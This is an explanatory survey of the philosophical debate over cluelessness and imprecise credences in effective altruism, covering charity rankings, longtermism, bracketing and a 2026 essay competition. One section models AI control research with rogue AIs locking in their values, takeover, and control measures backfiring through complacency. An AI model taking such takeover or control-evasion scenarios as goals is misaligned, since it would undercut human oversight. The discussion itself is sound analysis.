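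It is also unclear which result would be better. Mogensen describes evidence that a larger population puts more strain on the natural world and may make development goals harder to reach, but also tends to produce more inventions. Some philosophers think that extra lives worth living are good in themselves. Foreign money for health services may also have political effects if it weakens the pressure on governments to provide them.

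An invented example shows how much depends on these judgements. Let p be the credence that saving a child raises the long-run population (if it doesn't, it lowers it), and let g be the credence that a larger population is better. Suppose that the two questions are independent and that the population effect of saving one child is as good or as bad as 1,000 lives. The expected long-run effect is then

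1,000 × (2p − 1) × (2g − 1) lives.

If p and g are both 0.6, this is a gain of 40 lives. If g is 0.4 instead, it is a loss of 40, far more than the one life saved directly.

Setting g to exactly 0.5 would make the expected long-run effect zero, but Greaves thinks the principle of indifference doesn't justify this, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical. No plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

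Greaves is much more tentative about what this means for donors. A sceptic could say that each donor should settle on precise credences, calculate the expected values and give accordingly, and that donors have no special reason for discomfort. Greaves allows that this response "may in the end be the correct one". She explores imprecise credences because something deeper seems to be going on, but she isn't satisfied with maximality as an account of it. When the functions in a representor disagree about which of two acts is best, maximality permits either. That doesn't explain the discomfort, because people choose without anguish between options they know are equally good. She finds it more promising to say that in such cases there is no determinate fact about which act is permissible.

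Greaves also points out that decisions about careers, having children or going to war meet the same three conditions, yet most people make these decisions without feeling clueless. Would-be donors' unease may therefore have a psychological explanation unrelated to imprecise credences.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen turns the problem into a challenge to charity rankings. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for critically ill children. The average wish cost about $7,500, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that effective altruists would not pay for wishes because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal. His argument has three premises:

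1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's representor should include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
3. Nobody can rule out the maximality rule.

If the maximality rule is correct, an impartial donor need not prefer either the Against Malaria Foundation or Make-A-Wish to the other. Mogensen claims only that donors shouldn't rely on the usual ranking, not that it is wrong.

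Extinction risk shows why the first premise is plausible. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That implies a future of about 10¹⁶ lives, so a change in risk of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one life. Fewer malaria deaths would presumably affect the environment and the pace of invention, and so slightly change the risk. Suppose a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one child, and ignore the value of the wish. If the effect on extinction risk ranges across the donor's functions from a fall of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to a rise of the same size, the charities compare as follows.

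| Effect of the bednets on extinction risk | Expected future lives | Child saved | Total advantage over the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| No change | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Rises by 10⁻¹⁶ | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rises by 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Maximality gives no ranking here, because the wish does better under the last function. It would still give none if the donation saved two children, since the total would still run from −1 to +5. A donor with precise credences would have a ranking, but it too would depend on a guess about extinction. If she thought that the bednets raised the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, she should pay for the wish.

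### Other charities

Real donors have more than two options, and a third can matter. Suppose the representor contains only two functions, one on which a larger population is good and one on which it is bad. Suppose also that the third option is a family-planning charity that slows population growth.

| Charity | Expected value if a larger population is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | +4 | −2 |
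| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 0 |
| Family planning | −6 | +5 |

Make-A-Wish is best on neither function, so the liberal rule forbids it, though maximality still permits it. Mogensen thinks the pattern may be common, since anyone worried about a particular side effect of bednets could fund something that tackles it directly. But he isn't sure a suitable charity exists, because many sensible-looking programmes have failed or done harm. Even if one does, the liberal rule only partly restores the usual ranking, as the donor still can't rank bednets against family planning, which push the population in opposite directions.

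Mogensen expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that donors can avoid the problem by funding work on the long-term future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of artificial intelligence. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and intuitive guesses about what works have a poor record where they can be tested.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Mogensen says he can't prove that a rational donor's representor must be wide enough to include a function that favours Make-A-Wish. One proposed rule is that credences should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open, but the philosopher James Joyce has a counterexample. In it, a coin is drawn at random from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another equally biased towards the other. The coin might have any bias,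 but the credence in heads should still be exactly 1/2. Without a better rule, Mogensen's case rests "in large part on an appeal to intuition", though he thinks the intuition is strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who reject it. He is inclined to believe the orthodox rankings himself, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them while taking both the long term and the depth of the uncertainty seriously.

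### Are the two kinds of cluelessness really different?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails. The old woman might tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and they might grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, whose effects Greaves treats as a complex case. Yim expects most acts that affect other people to have systematic effects of this sort, and so thinks cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

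The example shows that a single act can involve both kinds of cluelessness, but the distinction can still apply to the act's effects. The few seconds' delay to passers-by has an exact counterpart if nobody stops, while the lesson to the grandchildren does not. If Yim is right, Mogensen's problem extends to everyday kindness, which makes his conclusion either more important or harder to believe.

### Lewis's alternative: precise but fragile credences

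The effective altruist Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that donors can't assume the unknown effects add up to nothing. But he thinks they can express deep uncertainty with a precise best guess, provided they recognise how easily it might change. He calls a credence fragile if more thought would probably move it, and resilient if it wouldn't. In simple cases credences are resilient, because no amount of study will reveal which movement of a hand prevents a hurricane. They are fragile in complex cases, such as whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future. Lewis considers this a very hard question, but he would expect his answer to shift after an hour's thought, or a decade's.

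On this view, we should respond to complex cluelessness by doing research. Lewis thinks effective altruists have made a grave mistake by carefully refining figures for child deaths while relying on naive guesses about questions that matter far more. His own guess is that fewer child deaths lead to economic growth, and that growth tends to improve the future. He therefore ranks the Against Malaria Foundation above Make-A-Wish, though he says this belief depends little on the bednet trials. If further study kept turning up considerations without end, each reversing the last, he would respond as he does to simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent.

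Lewis objects that maximality lets any single function in the representor block a ranking. Someone who thinks the chance of rain could be 0.05 or 0.7 usually finds one figure more reasonable than the other, and a precise credence makes use of that impression. Belief inertia can also make the block permanent. Even if several studies and a systematic review all found that bednets increase the population, a function that started with a low enough probability could still put it below 0.5. People also have only a dim idea of what their representor contains, so two representors may seem equally reasonable even though only one of them ranks the charities.

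Lewis also appeals to his forecasting record. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis answered 10% after almost no research, and no country did. Someone with imprecise credences that extended above 0.5 could not have judged betting against a referendum at even odds to be better than not betting. Lewis's forecast earned a Brier score of 0.02, where a perfect forecast scores 0 and an answer of 50% scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, while the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32. Quick guesses on hard questions therefore seem to beat chance, and Lewis infers that guesses about the long run will also be better than nothing.

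### How the imprecise side answers

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that imprecision differs from fragility. He imagines someone who can't say whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. An open letter supporting a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the person's credence was exactly 0.5, even this weak evidence should move it. But someone who has suspended judgement can reasonably remain undecided, and may expect to remain so after much more thought.

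DiGiovanni also doubts that research will always help, because studying the tractable parts of a question may leave the answer dependent on the intractable ones. For example, suppose that for bednets p is 0.6 and g, the credence that a larger population is better, runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The long-run effect of saving a child then runs from −40 to +40 lives. If researchers proved that bednets increase the population, p would rise to 1 and the range would widen to between −200 and +200 lives, leaving the donor no closer to a ranking.

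DiGiovanni thinks the forecasting record in areas such as geopolitics doesn't settle how precise credences should be, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. Lewis admits that nobody can score guesses about the long run, because none of those questions has resolved yet. His evidence counts against very wide credences about next year's politics, but much less strongly against wide credences about population and extinction, where forecasters have had no feedback on their errors.

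Lewis says that if someone forced him to choose between the charities, he shouldn't flip a coin. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't turn a guess into a belief. Donors can decide between the permitted options on other moral grounds, such as a duty to address present atrocities. A donor might reasonably choose bednets on such grounds, but she could no longer claim that they do the most good.

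DiGiovanni concedes that the boundaries of a representor are also somewhat arbitrary, though less so than a single number. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, his collaborator Clifton says he thinks most people already accept some imprecision, because they would find it silly for a friend to put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. He argues that the remaining question is how imprecise to be in each case.

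With the bednets, however, the width of the range can matter less than where it lies. If p is 0.6 and g runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, the long-run effect runs from −4 to +4 lives, which prevents a ranking. If g runs from 0.55 to 0.9 instead, the effect runs from +20 to +160 lives and the bednets rank higher on every function. Lewis could accept imprecise credences and keep his ranking if the evidence ruled out the functions on which saving children makes the future worse.

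## Does work on AI risk and the long-term future escape the problem?

Bednets affect the far future only as a side effect. Donors might hope for clearer expected benefits from work that aims at the far future directly, such as preventing advanced AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. That hope is central to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least a great deal, in deciding what to do now. Greaves, who raised the problem about bednets, defends longtermism with William MacAskill in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They don't believe any plausible degree of imprecision undermines their case. In particular, they think that on every function in any reasonable representor, efforts to reduce AI risk save more than 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, every function ranks that work above doing nothing, and so does maximality.

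DiGiovanni (*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, 2025) quotes this claim and replies that it badly understates how such work could backfire. Mogensen doubted that there was good evidence that far-future projects would succeed. DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that nobody can say whether these projects do more good than harm.

### The argument from unawareness

Unawareness is the condition of having never thought of some possible outcomes, or of conceiving of them too coarsely to evaluate them. Someone who had never considered that AI systems might pursue goals of their own could favour building superintelligence quickly, to protect humanity from other threats. DiGiovanni thinks effective altruists have made so many discoveries of this kind that they should expect more. In a summary of June 2026 he sets out his argument in three premises:

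1. The normative premise: to prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
2. The conceptual premise: if people understand the consequences coarsely enough, they have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. Neither an exact number nor an informal best guess gets round this.
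3. The empirical premise: people's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. The conclusion covers only impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone affected, however distant. DiGiovanni thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. He also allows that far more evidence and better theories might one day make some actions comparable.

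### The AI control example

DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. He supposes that the long-run future will settle into one of four states. In the first three, rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans and relatively malevolent humans respectively lock in their values and then colonise space. The fourth covers everything else. The value of the research is the sum, over the four states, of the change it makes to each state's probability multiplied by that state's value.

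DiGiovanni guesses that AI control changes the probability of the rogue-AI state by −0.02 to +0.01, the benevolent state by −0.005 to +0.01, and everything else by −0.021 to +0.026. The changes in the table fall within those ranges, and the malevolent state's probability stays the same. The values of the states are invented for illustration: 1 for the benevolent state, 0.2 for everything else, and either 0 or 0.8 for the rogue-AI state.

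| Case | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Everything else | Value of rogue-AI state | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research works, rogue AIs would do badly | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.012 |
| Research works, rogue AIs would do fairly well | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.8 | −0.004 |
| Research backfires | +0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.006 |

In the middle row, the research works as intended, but the outcome it prevents would have been better than some of the alternatives. DiGiovanni calls this a failure of outcome robustness. He finds it unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by AIs, since human motives vary widely and some are frightening. The last row shows a failure of implementation robustness. For example, AI companies that adopt control measures might grow complacent, making a takeover more likely. The research might also affect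 dangers outside the model's main categories, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons.

A donor could take a weighted average of the three rows. Equal weights give a gain of about 0.0007, but weights of 20%, 40% and 40% give a loss of 0.0016. DiGiovanni calls any choice of weights arbitrary because he sees no reason to prefer one set over another. He says he pulled his own figures "out of thin air", and that this supports his argument, because nobody has grounds for narrower ones.

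He gives two reasons why the ranges should be wide. The first is that people don't come across new possibilities at random. Someone keen to act may think mostly of ways acting would help, while someone averse to risk may think mostly of dangers. The second is that the possibilities they do think of are vague. Campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might prevent atrocities against AI systems, or it might help hostile AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. Dividing the future into finer categories helps only up to a point, because each category still contains good and bad versions that nobody can weigh against each other.

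The calculation shows that the sign can flip within DiGiovanni's ranges, but not that the ranges are right. Greaves and MacAskill could accept the arithmetic and reject the last two rows as unreasonable. Mogensen's second premise raises a similar dispute about which functions a rational donor's representor must include.

### Objections and replies

According to DiGiovanni, Greaves and MacAskill argue in the 2025 version of their paper that unawareness challenges exact expected values no more deeply than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that someone who is merely uncertain can specify the outcomes they are trading off, while someone who is unaware of some outcomes can't. A donor could still assign a number to "everything I haven't thought of", so his answer works only if any such number would be arbitrary.

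MacAskill has also said that, for the effects of changing who gets born, the chance of harm "cancels out" against the chance of doing even more good than expected. Greaves agrees that those effects cancel. The AI researcher Nate Soares makes a broader claim about unforeseen events. If he has no idea what they will look like and no reason to think they make an outcome more or less likely, he leaves his credence where it is and expects it to move more in future. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Discovering a new danger, for instance, should change what people expect of the dangers they haven't yet discovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, thought this was good news, since donors could update in the direction of the discovery. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries point in several directions and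 that their combined implication is unclear.

DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo the objection that people can't precisely model the consequences of ordinary decisions either, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this happens with choices about the good of the whole cosmos but not with everyday choices. Jim Buhler suggests a way to test this in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026). He starts from an idealised case in which pressing a button would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adds realistic complications one at a time to find where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, the refusal to accept even that the external world exists, and points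 out that people who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost none left. The comparison is less damaging if DiGiovanni can defend his distinction between cosmic and everyday choices, because everyday beliefs would then survive.

Incomparability also conflicts with principles of deference, according to which people should follow the preferences they know they would have if they were better informed. DiGiovanni credits this objection to Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and colleagues (2025). In one example, a coin toss decides which of two incomparable prizes goes in the left box and which in the right, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold either prize, so the extra dollar makes the left box better. But the chooser knows that if she looked inside both boxes, she would find the prizes still incomparable despite the dollar,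 and would no longer prefer the left box.

DiGiovanni replies that deference principles don't show which action has better expected consequences, or why, so they can't justify an impartial preference. He makes the same reply to money-pump arguments. This lets him keep his normative premise, but the preference about the boxes remains strange, and someone who finds the deference principles more convincing than that premise could reasonably reject it.

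### Bracketing

Some effective altruists accept that they are clueless about total consequences but still want to help people. They could use bracketing, setting aside the consequences they are clueless about and comparing actions by the rest. A donor who sets aside the unclear effects of bednets on later generations can rank bednets above granting wishes. Bracketing also sets aside most of the expected benefit of longtermist work, so it tends to favour near-term causes such as global health. AI safety work could still count for its benefits to people alive today, but only if donors could tell that it makes those people safer.

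*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, the chooser considers which action is better for each person, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the stakes for the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom it is clear which action is better for the group as a whole. In the paper's main example, she has no idea how likely an event E is, so her credence in it covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

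| Action and event | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if E doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if E doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is better for person 1 whether or not E occurs. For person 2, A is better only if E's probability is above 2/3, and for person 3 only if it is below 1/3, so both comparisons are unclear. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores persons 2 and 3 and selects A. Top-down bracketing counts all three people together and selects B, because B produces more total welfare whether or not E occurs. Kollin and his co-authors prefer the top-down version for that reason. Both versions can rank actions in a circle, though they argue that a natural extension to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting this.

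Before the paper appeared, DiGiovanni had worried that donors could get the answer they wanted by choosing which effects to set aside. A donor might be confident that bednets save lives and set aside their other effects because she is clueless about them. She might equally be confident that bednets make one particular happy future less likely, and set aside the rest, including the lives saved, on the same grounds. Considering each person's prospects as a whole prevents this, but it raises difficulties about people whose existence depends on what the donor does.

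### The 2026 essay competition

*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) invited responses to DiGiovanni's argument. It offered $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry that solved the problem or decisively moved the debate. The competition drew 76 essays, and the judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August.

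Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the philosopher Elliott Thornley had won the $2,500 first prize. Thornley imagines a chooser so clueless about a proposition X that her credence in it runs from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The last row adds a fourth option, tossing a fair coin to decide between the two bets.

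| Option | Expected lives saved at p = 0.005 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet saves more lives in expectation than the certain option on every probability function, so the normative premise gives the chooser no justification for preferring either bet to saving one life for certain. Yet on every function, at least one of the bets saves many more lives in expectation. Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to save only the one life, and concludes that the normative premise is false.

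A defender of the premise might not share that intuition, so Thornley gives a second argument. The coin toss saves 50 lives in expectation on every function, so by DiGiovanni's own standard the chooser is justified in preferring it to the certain life. The same argument applies to the ambulances in the earlier clinic example. They prevent 4 deaths, while a coin toss between the medicines and the nurses prevents 5 in expectation on every function. More generally, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an option isn't best on any function, some lottery over the available options beats it on all of them.

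Thornley can therefore refute DiGiovanni's conclusion with a single real action that isn't best on any function. He suggests giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. To judge that best, a donor would have to think it better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and she could hardly conclude that by reflecting on her present evidence. Conversely, if an action is the single best option on some function, no alternative beats it on every function. Thornley recommends avoiding actions that are best on no function and choosing one that is the single best on some function, for instance by asking what credences one would give if forced and maximising expected value on those. He remarks that this is almost where the debate began.

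The Make-A-Wish step has a gap, because if a cent makes no difference, the three donations could tie for best. Clifton also questioned the lotteries, because once the coin has landed, the chooser holds a bet that she doesn't prefer to the certain life, so she has to commit in advance. Thornley agreed that this was odd but thought that avoiding it would mean giving up a principle that defenders of imprecise credences should accept. Clifton's main reservation was that being best on one function is very weak support for an option, and he didn't want it to override other moral views. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

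Magnus Vinding shared second place with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which attacks the maximality rule. Suppose an action's expected effect on a group of people facing lifelong torture ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality doesn't rank the action above doing nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence then removes the nanosecond, maximality suddenly requires the action. Vinding argues that one option can instead be better than another to a degree. When neither is better on every function, one measure he suggests is

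(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

If A's expected value runs from −1 to 100 and B's from −100 to 1, A is favoured to degree 99/101, or about 0.98. In the earlier bednet example, where the advantage over a wish ran from −2 to +4, the measure favours bednets to degree 1/3. Vinding would use such comparisons to wager on the best-supported strategies. His leading candidates are doing research that improves the comparisons and building up money and people that altruists can redirect later.

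Adding the same background event to two options can reverse their ranking by midpoint. Suppose A's expected values on four probability functions are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B's are 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range has the higher midpoint. If the same background event, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on those functions, is added to both, A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1. B is then ahead, although the difference between them on each function hasn't changed. Clifton counted this as a serious fault. Vinding thought it might be defensible and was less bad than what maximality implies, and he doesn't insist on midpoints. Clifton and DiGiovanni also doubted that anyone knows the ends of the ranges well enough to say which option is ahead. DiGiovanni added that building up resources could itself have large unintended effects on which values become locked in.

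The pseudonymous author Impartial Partially (2026) won the other second prize for *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. In the three-person example, person 1 has a clear complaint if the chooser picks B, while the other two have no clear complaint about either action. The author argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so the chooser should compare prospects person by person before adding anything up, even when that means choosing the action with less total welfare.

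Mogensen wasn't sure that the example supports this. Under B, someone is certain to get 20 units of welfare. If the chooser calls that person Twiggy, A is certainly worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing. DiGiovanni moved towards the bottom-up version but doubted that it would guide real decisions, because bednets seem good for some far-future people and bad for others. Clifton raised a related problem about Alice, a happy person who will exist only if the donor does A. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice counts in favour of A, and vast numbers of possible people like her could make the total unclear again. Impartial Partially replied that non-existent people have no welfare level, but accepted that a life of terrible suffering would count against creating it. Bracketing thus favours bednets most clearly in examples where the choice doesn't affect who will exist.

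The judges saw some promise in the winning approaches, but Aldred and Tremlett reported that their minds "have not been significantly changed". They withheld the $50,000 prize, which remains open. The essays failed to meet a high standard, since all three judges were well-informed defenders of the problem who had published work developing it.

### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry that the judges didn't shortlist, used computer simulations. A human entrant picked the line of argument, and the AI model Claude Fable 5 then wrote the whole essay and its code. In the main simulation, agents chose between a safe option worth zero and ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. They made 500 choices in each of 300 runs and saw noisy results after each choice.

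An agent with precise credences gained about 661 units on average. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among the options maximality permits gained about 670, so the two did about equally well. A third agent with the same imprecise credences took the safe option unless a project looked good even on its worst-case probability function. It never tried a project, so it didn't learn or gain anything.

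Precise credences lost their advantage in a second simulation, where agents made a single choice and never saw the result. Best guesses did no better than coin tosses. A third model compared staying in a familiar area, worth 1 unit per step, with exploring an unfamiliar one that would yield either 2 units per step or a single loss of 50. Over 10 steps, exploring was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 0.84. Over 500 steps, the threshold fell to 0.09. For an agent whose credence in success ranged from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring was then better on every probability function in its set.

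DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default, since his argument gives no impartial reason to favour it either. He also objected that exploring may not reveal all the considerations that determine whether an action is good, and that nobody knows how many steps remain to use what they learn. The third model assumes that a single visit reveals everything relevant about the unfamiliar area. Donors can run a trial to learn whether a clinic treats more patients, but not to learn how AI control research affects the next million years.
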